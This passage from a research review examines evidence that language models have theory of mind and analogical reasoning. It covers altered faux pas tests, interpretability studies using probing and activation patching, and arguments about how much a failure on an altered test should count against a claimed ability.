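Whether these answers were wrong is debatable. Another of the journal's reviewers reacted as GPT-4 did to a story about a man who insults an apple pie, and knew of a similar case with a banana cake. Strachan and colleagues then found that people gave the expected answer to the pie story only 78% of the time. They replaced it in the article with the curtains story, for which the figure was 92%. Human scores can therefore also show which items have doubtful expected answers.

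The researchers considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers. It might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, considered both possibilities without finding either more likely, or judged that she probably didn't know but avoided committing to that answer without proof. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it failed to notice the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

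Only the question had changed, so GPT-4's poor score had come from caution and not from an inability to find the likelier explanation. Altered versions had mostly cast doubt on high scores, but this one overturned a reported failure. Strachan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the caution came from training meant to stop the models from making things up. The reviewer who had asked for edited stories objected that such caution should also have hurt GPT-4 on hints, where the evidence is incomplete too. Strachan and colleagues replied that a question about a hint encourages speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires the model to commit to an answer.

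The perfect score is still little evidence of how GPT-4 reached its answers. When it added an explanation, the reasoning was most often circular. For example, it said that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realising that Jill had just bought them. It rarely gave the better argument, that someone who had known would have been more tactful. The right answer was also still the same in every story, that the speaker did not know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would have scored 100% too.

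### Stories in which the speaker did know

That worry applied most to Llama 2, which had beaten people on the original faux pas test despite being the weakest of the three models on most of the other tests. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy and wrote poetry at school, meets Amanda from his English class at a reunion. In the first ending, she tells him she hopes that an awkward boy who wrote poetry won't be there. In the second, she asks where the bar is, and in the third, she asks him whether he still writes poetry. The question is always whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class.

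A person or model that uses the story should mostly answer "didn't know" for the first ending and "knew" for the third. The 900 people who took this test shifted their answers in this way, and so did GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A habit of assuming ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4's success with the reworded question. GPT-4 was still more cautious than people. With the neutral ending, it gave an uncertain answer in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people, although uncertainty is a sensible response to a question about the bar. With the third ending, it was uncertain in 17 of 90 cases, while people never were.

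Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral ending, so it made some use of the story. But its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. This suggests that its near-perfect score on the original test came largely from a bias towards answering "didn't know", which the original test could not reveal because that was always the right answer.

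Llama 2's answers suggest a second bias. When asked whether anyone had said something they should not have, it answered "yes" for every story and every ending, including one in which a colleague only mentions that her alarm clock has broken. GPT-4 reported an offensive remark in about 15% of the neutral stories, close to the 19% for people.

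## Evidence from inside the models

A model can reach the same right answers by different methods. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that some networks trained from scratch to complete abstract sequences first solved the task with simple statistics, then developed a method based on abstract roles with more training. A test score may not reveal which method a model is using, so researchers have also studied the computations inside models. Outsiders can do this only with models whose parameters are public, which excludes the versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 that started the disputes over theory of mind and analogy.

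### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to use only these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a character thinks a cup is blue or red. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the numbers contain information about the character's belief.

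Even when researchers can read information from a model's activity, the model may not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand does not use the child's age. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts with different right answers, copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and let the model finish. If the answer changes as predicted, the copied part influences the answer. They can also disable a component (ablation) or add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity (steering).

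In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Their probes detected more signs of emotional processing and fewer of analytical processing in the steered model, and they concluded that emotional understanding produces the better answers. The change in accuracy shows that steering affects the answers. The evidence for their explanation is much weaker because it comes from probes, and the emotional signals may accompany the improvement without causing it.

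Patching can also mislead, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because the copied numbers may not fit the rest of the run, or a second component may do the same job and hide the effect. The evidence is stronger if copying a component's activity restores a behaviour, disabling the component destroys it, and both results hold for new examples.

### Who filled which cup

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories about two people in a restaurant. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it. It answered 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the stories also stated who could see whose actions. The patching experiments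 used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

They propose that the model tags each person, container and drink with its order of appearance. At each drink, it stores the tags of its person and container. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model finds the drink with matching tags and retrieves that drink's own tag, "second drink". It then uses that tag to look up the drink itself. The researchers call this retrieval of earlier information a lookback.

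To test this, the researchers paired each story with another that reversed the order of the people and containers and used new drinks. The answer to the first story was coffee, the second drink mentioned, while the answer to the other was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's activity at the last token before the answer in the tea story to the same point in the coffee story.

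| Activity copied | Answer to the coffee story | What the activity seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coffee | |
| From a layer between 34 and 52 | Beer | "The first drink" |
| From a layer after 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the most informative result because it is not the right answer to either question. If the copied numbers mean "the first drink", the model should output "beer", since beer comes first in the coffee story. A model that had already retrieved "coffee" or "tea" by that point would not be expected to output "beer". The switch to "tea" occurred in all 80 cases, and the researchers report that the switch to "beer" was also consistent. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

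Other stories included a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." When the researchers copied the model's activity at that sentence into a story in which Bob could not see Carla, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23, while copying activity at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to copy both, which suggests that the model connects the sentence and the question by matching a tag at one with a tag at the other. They have not established exactly what information passes between the two.

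These stories require less theory of mind than the popcorn and cat stories. Each container is filled only once, so a person either knows what is in it or has no belief about it, and is never wrong. The prompt also states that people form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the model did not have to work out that seeing leads to knowing, the step at which GPT-4 seemed to fail in Pi and colleagues' experiment. All the containers are opaque, so none of the stories resembles Ullman's edits.

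Prakash and colleagues also ran a few of their experiments on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. They found similar steps at similar layers, but different parts of the model's activity carried the information. They call this evidence preliminary. The model may use one general procedure that takes a different form in each kind of story, or it may have learned a separate but similar procedure for each.

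### What Anna believes and what is true

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They studied models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they found one small part of the activity, which they call the value slot, that holds a colour, and another, which they call the router, that selects whose colour to report.

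To test the router, they took a small part of the model's activity on a text about a different object in a different colour and copied it into the end of a question about the cup. In all 90 test items for each model, the answer switched between the colour Anna believed the cup to be and its real colour. The models never named the other object's colour, as they should have if the copied activity had carried a colour.

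A search through a large network can find a part that changes the answer when manipulated, even though the model doesn't normally use that part. The researchers therefore also removed the router from ordinary runs. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

Reading the value slot with a probe and changing it gave different evidence about how the model separates belief from reality. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour words could tell perfectly whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But when the researchers changed the slot, between 87% and 95% of its effect on one kind of question carried over to the other. The model did not use the information in the slot to choose between belief and reality there. The router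 made that choice when the model reached the question.

Steele and colleagues designed their texts to rule out some of the shortcuts that critics had found in theory-of-mind tests. They varied the order of the clauses so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour, and they mentioned two colours so that it could not succeed by copying the only one. On questions about what one person thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

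They also included a minimal edit that changes the right answer. In the story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The model passes this altered version, but the text explicitly describes what the character saw, as it does in Kosinski's true-belief controls.

The router may not be specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion study of smaller models, found that a part of the activity that controls one kind of context also largely controls others. The contexts included beliefs, the past, hypothetical situations and paintings, as in "In the painting, the cup is green." The models thus seem to have a general way of tracking the context in which each statement holds. People may also use general abilities to reason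 about beliefs, so this doesn't rule out theory of mind. But a model could have such a mechanism and still be poor at working out what someone can see.

### Roles instead of remembered words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, who led the original study of GPT-3, addressed the dispute over analogy in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Llama-3.1 70B two complete sequences of random tokens and an unfinished third, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The answer is "ks", because the third token repeats the first. In other problems, it repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time. Remembered associations between words could not have helped it, because the tokens were random.

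The researchers traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers tag each token with a role, A or B, according to which tokens match. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the token with that role.

In the main patching test, two prompts used the same tokens, but the token that ended each complete sequence had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Copying the early or middle heads' activity between the prompts shifted the model towards the other token in the unfinished sequence, as expected if the heads carry roles. Disabling the most influential heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling the least influential heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them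 were disabled. The patching results in the first version of the study come from only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that models completed 17% of the sequences correctly after one example. Patching in activity from a run with a different number of examples raised this to 88%. The three stages were already present and working before the models became accurate, so a low score does not always mean that the mechanism is missing.

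Yang and colleagues found the three groups in all nine of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and did poorly on the task, showed little sign of the first group. The researchers also found similar stages for letter strings and verbal analogies, though partly in different heads. They consider these results strikingly at odds with the view that language models only do approximate retrieval. That is a fair conclusion for the random sequences, because no remembered text could supply the answer.

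This evidence supports weaker conclusions about the disputed letter strings. The random sequences require only noticing that two tokens are the same, whereas most puzzles with a shuffled alphabet also require applying "next" in an unfamiliar order. GPT-3's scores with the shuffled alphabet also differed according to whether a puzzle required this. Yang and colleagues' letter strings did use "next" and "previous", but their main text doesn't mention shuffled alphabets.

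*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined activity inside Llama-3.1 70B as it worked on shuffled alphabets and symbols. The researchers found no representation of "next" that stayed the same across tasks. They left out "previous" because the model almost never got it right. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the lack of such a representation may explain why models have trouble with new alphabets. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, since a model could have general roles but a notion of "next" that depends on a familiar order. However, the evidence comes from comparing patterns of activity, which doesn't show that the missing representation causes the failures. Testing that would require supplying the representation and seeing whether the answers improve.

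### Following a changed rule

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* describes a counterfactual task in which the answer to every sum is one too high. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of these sums right. The results suggest that the model first works out the ordinary sum and that a few attention heads then add one. When the researchers replaced the output of six such heads with their output on a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

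The researchers also inserted the output of nine heads into prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no addition. This pushed the model's answer from 3 towards 4, so the heads seem to carry "add one" as a separate instruction. They found the same mechanism in base-eight addition, where 5 + 4 is written as 11, two more than the ordinary 9.

A model can thus follow a changed rule by applying the usual one and correcting the result. This makes it harder to infer from a drop in scores that a model relies on a narrow procedure. Gemma's addition is tied to base ten, as Wu and colleagues suspected of other models, but Gemma can still use that addition to get answers under another rule. The correction probably becomes harder the more the new rule differs from the usual one.

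Much less is known about how models process causal questions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) used patching to locate where observational data interfere with what a model infers from interventions. The result concerns how a model weighs these two kinds of evidence and doesn't show how models answer the questions in CLadder or Corr2Cause.

### The missing experiment

The mechanisms for beliefs and roles are evidence against pure recall, because they work with arbitrary combinations of names, drinks, colours or tokens, and the models' answers change as the proposed procedure predicts. But the text in the belief studies usually states who saw what, so these studies don't show whether a model can infer it, as Ullman's transparent-container tests require.

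Nobody seems to have traced one of these mechanisms through an altered version of a test that the same model fails. Prakash and colleagues and Yang and colleagues patched only examples that the models had answered correctly, so their results explain successes. The same mechanism may not operate when a model fails a similar-looking example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that the components responsible for one variant often could not account for the other, though some changes of wording did not have this effect.

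GPT-4 usually passed Pi and colleagues' test about Anna and the mislabelled ice cream once they added to the story that she recognised what was inside. If an open model shows the same pattern, researchers could copy its internal activity from the story with that addition into the one without it, one position at a time. This might show whether the model never connects Anna with the ice cream, or makes the connection but answers from the label anyway.

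*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies patching to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions about what one person believes another believes. It separates questions that a shortcut, such as reporting the actual state of affairs, would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Researchers can then check whether a mechanism also operates on the questions where the shortcut fails.

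## Does failure on an altered version refute the ability?

Few researchers have traced what happens inside a model while it fails an altered test, so most of them argue from its answers. When critics conclude from a failure that an ability is missing, their argument usually has this form:

1. A system with the ability would pass the altered version.
2. The model fails the altered version.
3. Nothing except a lack of the ability explains the failure.
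4. So the model lacks the ability.

Having an ability does not guarantee success, since people who can multiply still make mistakes. The most anyone can claim is that a system with the ability would normally pass, so the first two statements are not enough to prove the last. The argument also needs the third statement, to rule out cases where a system with the ability fails for some other reason.

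### The same answers or the same procedure

Whether an ability should carry over to an altered test depends partly on what it means to have it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between inferring the same mental states from someone's actions as people do and using the same procedure to infer them. They point out that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns the answers, while critics mostly design their tests to probe the procedure. Both sides can be right, because a model could give the same answers as people while using a different procedure.

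Millière and Rathkopf object to using the human procedure as the standard. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's method can't be general if it differs from ours. A network that had learned a general way of adding would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a table of memorised sums would not be. What a failure shows therefore depends on whether the standard is the human procedure or any general method.

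| Having the ability means | What a failure on an altered version suggests |
|---|---|
| Giving the answers people give | The match has limits, provided that people pass this version |
| Using the procedure people use | The procedures differ, provided that the human one handles both versions |
| Using some general procedure | The model's procedure is too narrow |

Altered tests fit the last standard best because they measure how far a model's success extends as the problem varies. They are a poor way to find out whether a model works the way people do, since two general procedures can fail on different problems.

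Abilities also come in degrees. GPT-4 got some base-nine sums right but most wrong, so it is hard to say that it either has or lacks the ability to add. One unexplained failure would refute an all-or-nothing ability, but when an ability comes in degrees, the failure shows one of its limits, and the useful result is where that limit lies.

If the graded view treats every failure as showing only that the ability is narrower than someone thought, no failure can count against the claim that the model has it. A defender of the view therefore has to say before the test which variations the ability should cover. No result with a shuffled alphabet can refute the claim that GPT-3 can solve letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, but that claim is much narrower than the claim that GPT-3 can reason by analogy.

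### Whether the model failed

Whether a model failed depends on the answer key and the method of scoring. Some answer keys are doubtful, like the one for the driver who comes to a road sign he can't read. Results can also be unstable, like the one that changed when Ullman's prompt had an extra space. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell complains that almost all studies of benchmark performance report only accuracy, without checking whether a model gives the same answer to a repeated prompt.

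Whether a model fails can also depend on whether the researcher looks at its reply or at the probabilities it gives to possible answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, may be unable to reply in the format that a false-belief test requires. It may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

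Scoring can also hide failures. Mitchell's group gave reasoning models puzzles in which a solver sees how some coloured grids change and applies the same rule to a new grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules either did not fit the examples or fitted them without using the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

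### Other causes of a failure

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model that fails a test of an ability must lack that ability. They describe three other kinds of cause for such a failure.

The most familiar explanation for such a failure is an auxiliary demand, such as having to count letters in an analogy test. Hu and Frank measured how much such demands matter by testing 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in two formats on each of four tasks. On Webb and colleagues' digit grids, for example, the harder format required a model to write the answer, while the easier one only required it to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The harder format lowered smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four tasks. One model, OLMo 7B, also showed its abilities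 earlier in training in the easier format.

Guessing may explain part of this result for the digit grids. A model that can't solve a grid will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by chance but will almost never produce it without one, which widens the gap for weak models. Guessing can't explain the result for grammar, where both formats offered a choice between two sentences. If Hu and Frank are right, a failure by a small or old model is weaker evidence than the same failure by a large one. When a newer model passes an altered test that its predecessor failed, part of the improvement may come from handling the format better.

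A second cause of failure is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose before it answers. One of its tasks was to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same parameters and the same question, the model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.

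The last cause is interference, where one process in a network disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 is 2) developed a general method while still relying partly on memorised answers, and their scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the memorised part. Something similar could happen when an altered false belief task triggers the stock answer to the classic version. It is debatable whether such a model has the ability, since it would be like a driver abroad who knows the local rule but doesn't reliably keep to the correct side of the road.

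Millière and Rathkopf propose distinguishing an auxiliary cause from a missing ability by asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts. The criterion is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of the model's internal workings, which nobody outside OpenAI could have had for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

The wording of a story can also mislead a solver. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss Shapira and colleagues' story about a hard drive full of audio files with a label that, "confusingly", reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, but after reading "confusingly", the reader already expects someone to be confused. They also imagine a version of the transparent-bag story which adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. People watching a puppet show would take this for granted, but someone reading it in a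 story may wonder why the author mentions it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

Comparisons between people and models can be unfair in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

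Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a task suited to it. In one of his examples, image-recognition programs labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would describe the patterns that way, but the programs could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than they would have by chance.

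Firestone also describes a failure that such adjustments do not explain. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, a judgment people find trivial. Human limits could not explain the gap, because people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. A failure becomes strong evidence of a missing ability when researchers have tested the likely alternative explanations and ruled them out.

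An excuse for a failure is much weaker if no one has tested it, because every test has extra demands that anyone can name afterward. Kosinski reasonably suggested that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency, but this did not hold up when Pi and colleagues tested it.

For some purposes, it does not matter why a model fails. Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that developers may want to apply the strictest standard to a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. Someone who gets bad advice from a model is no better off if the model had the relevant ability but failed to use it.

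### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

Ullman argues that a few unusual failures should count for more than a high average. He imagines a machine that gets 100 easy products right but fails on 213 × 261. It could have got the easy products right either by memorising a table or by learning to multiply, so only the failure helps to distinguish the two explanations.

The example works because everyone knows what a general method of multiplication is and that it applies to 213 × 261. Larger numbers require more steps but no new kind of step. There is no agreed method for working out what others believe, so it is less clear which changes to a test such a method should handle. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that people also know some products by heart. Finding a table in the machine therefore would not rule out that it also had a general method.

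Ullman also argues that researchers should begin with a strong presumption that a language model has no theory of mind, because people see faces in clouds and have credited the wind and germs with minds. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to distrust a test score, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The tendency can still influence how researchers choose and interpret their tests. Ullman's better reason for doubt is that models learn from vastly more text than any child receives.

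Ullman also argues more broadly that people judge minds by more than behaviour. For example, a recorded voice that wishes every customer a nice day is not being friendly. He draws on the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each reply, searching for conversations that match everything typed so far. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every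 reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

This is a powerful argument against inferring intelligence from passed tests alone, and it applies equally to altered tests. Block's machine would pass those too, since its list includes every edited popcorn story that fits into an hour, and only looking inside the machine would reveal the list. A real model could not store such a list. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different strings of ten words, most of them nonsense but far too many to write out. Success on many unpredictable alterations is therefore good evidence that a real system has something more general than a stored list.

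Block does not support inferring a missing ability from failure either. He distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so, and a paralysed person can have the capacity without the disposition. He also denies that intelligence requires processing information as humans do. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but processed information differently. He excludes certain methods, such as looking up a stored reply, but leaves many others open.

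### Applying the same standard to people

If the argument from failure were applied to people, it would wrongly imply that they lack basic abilities. People fail Wason's card task and tend to give the wrong answer about the transparent containers, but few psychologists would conclude that adults can't reason or lack a theory of mind. They usually blame haste, inattention or an odd question.

Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for judging non-human performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers have thought hard about how to evaluate machines sceptically, but have applied very little of that scepticism to the human performance they use for comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar tests, where a researcher might require a network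 to be nearly perfect while dismissing people's errors as slips. It suggests two ways to be consistent. Researchers can discount some of a network's errors too, where there is evidence that something interferes with the network's use of its knowledge. Or they can count people's errors against them, if the people and the network took the test under matched conditions.

Critics have a good answer to part of this, which is that a failure has to be weighed against other evidence of the ability. A person who fails one puzzle about beliefs has used theory of mind successfully all day, in situations nobody designed as a test. For GPT-3.5 in early 2023, the disputed tests were a large part of the evidence. Treating the two failures differently is fair if the reason is this other evidence, but when that evidence is equally good, it is unfair to count the same error as a slip by a person and as proof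 that a model lacks the ability.

### Can behaviour count for nothing?

*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a stronger form of scepticism. Some critics suggest that test results are evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to take them seriously, such as a known feature of the system that supports the ability. One such feature might be a connection between the system's words and the things they refer to. Rushing finds this rule in work by Emily Bender, Gary Marcus and others, who want to avoid attributing minds to systems that have none.

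On a crude reading of the rule, passes count for nothing and failures count against the ability. This is inconsistent, because a person's confidence before a test should equal the average of their confidence after each result, weighted by how likely they think that result is:

P(ability) = P(pass) × P(ability | pass) + P(fail) × P(ability | fail)

If failing a test would lower confidence that a model has an ability, passing the same test must raise it. Someone who is almost sure that the model will fail should therefore change their mind only a little if it does, and a great deal if it passes. A critic can still give little weight to a pass on the original popcorn story and much more to a failure on an edited one, because those are different tests.

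On a more careful reading, results are evidence only once we know whether the system has the special feature. Rushing proves that this reading has an absurd consequence. The table illustrates the proof with made-up figures for the share of systems that have the ability.

| | Systems that pass | Systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 90% | 70% |
| Without the feature | 30% | 10% |

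In each row, a pass is evidence of the ability. For results to be no evidence overall, the pass and fail columns must have the same average. Both averages are 50% if one-third of the systems that pass and two-thirds of those that fail have the feature. But then a system that fails is twice as likely to have the feature as one that passes. Rushing remarks that a trash can's failure to answer our questions would then make it more likely to have the feature, such as a connection between words and things.

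Counting results as very weak evidence doesn't help much. Rushing shows that the same absurdity usually follows unless nearly every system passes, and no one thinks of answering questions or writing poems as something nearly every system does.

The proof applies only to people who accept the whole rule. Ullman and most other critics of the original tests take the more moderate position that a pass is weak evidence when a simple shortcut would also have produced it. This is close to Rushing's recommendation to weigh each result by how likely it would be under each plausible account of how the system works, and to revise those accounts when a result is surprising.

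### How far one failure should lower confidence

That advice can be put into numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that systems without the ability fail a certain altered item 90% of the time. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The effect of a failure now depends on how often systems with the ability also fail the item. If p is the starting confidence, a the failure rate of able systems and u that of the others, then

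P(ability | fail) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)u)

If able systems fail 5% of the time, the probability that a system has the ability after it fails is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.45), or about 5%. If they fail 50% of the time, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 36%. The same failure is therefore much stronger evidence against the ability in the first case. The table also gives results for a sceptic who starts with a probability of 10% and an optimist who starts with 80%.

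| Starting confidence | After a failure, if able systems fail 5% | After a failure, if able systems fail 50% | After a pass, if able systems fail 5% | After a pass, if able systems fail 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 6% | 51% | 36% |
| 50% | 5% | 36% | 90% | 83% |
| 80% | 18% | 69% | 97% | 95% |

After one failure on the better item, even the optimist should put the chance that the model has the ability at only 18%. After a failure on the worse item, the optimist and the sceptic can still reasonably disagree about whether the model probably has the ability. If systems with the ability failed an item as often as systems without it, a failure would give neither of them a reason to change their estimate. The transparent-container stories may be close to this case, since people usually got them wrong too.

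Several failures can together be strong evidence against an ability, even if each is weak evidence alone. With the worse item, a failure is 1.8 times as likely without the ability as with it (0.9 / 0.5). For five independent failures, the combined ratio is about 19 (1.8^5), slightly more than the 18 from a single failure on the better item (0.9 / 0.05). But failures are seldom independent. If a model fails five shuffled-alphabet puzzles because it can't count letters reliably, the last four failures add very little evidence to the first.

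The deciding figure is how often models that have the ability still fail the item, and it is also the hardest to find. To observe it directly, a researcher would already have to know which models have the ability. Human scores give the failure rate for people who have the ability, but that rate may be much lower than the models' if a demand such as counting is harder for models, or higher if people skim and models don't. Researchers therefore have to get the figure from further experiments on the models themselves.

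### What an informative altered test needs

The most direct of these experiments use matched controls. Each altered item should have a control that matches it in length, wording and extra demand but does not require the ability. In the transparent-bag story, the control could ask whether Sam can see the popcorn, and in a shuffled-alphabet puzzle, how far apart two letters are. If a model fails both the altered item and the control, the result is not clear evidence about the ability. If it fails only the altered item, the extra demand alone does not explain the failure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that researchers list the demands they know of and design controls for them, which also lets readers see which demands nobody has checked.

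Researchers also need human scores on the same items, with the same instructions and worked examples that the models get. Without them, nobody could tell which of Ullman's edits were sound. A low human score on an item rules out the claim that anyone with the ability would pass, though the item may still be useful.

A comprehension check has to cover the operation that the task requires. For letter strings, it has to ask how far apart two letters are as well as which letter comes next. The check should also involve as little as possible of the ability under test, unlike Hodel and West's, which consisted of more analogies. Reporting scores separately for the items on which the model passed the check also helps.

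Researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they run the test. Otherwise defenders can attribute any failure to an extra demand in the task, and critics can attribute any pass to a shortcut. Hu and Frank offered a testable hypothesis, that the gap between easy and hard formats should shrink as models grow, and they did not find a significant effect on one of their four tasks. Researchers who attribute failures on letter-string puzzles to counting should likewise predict which puzzles a model will fail and how much its score will rise when it no longer has to count. Critics should say beforehand what score would persuade them that the model has the ability. Researchers can announce a prediction while keeping the items private until they have run the test, so that developers can't train on them.
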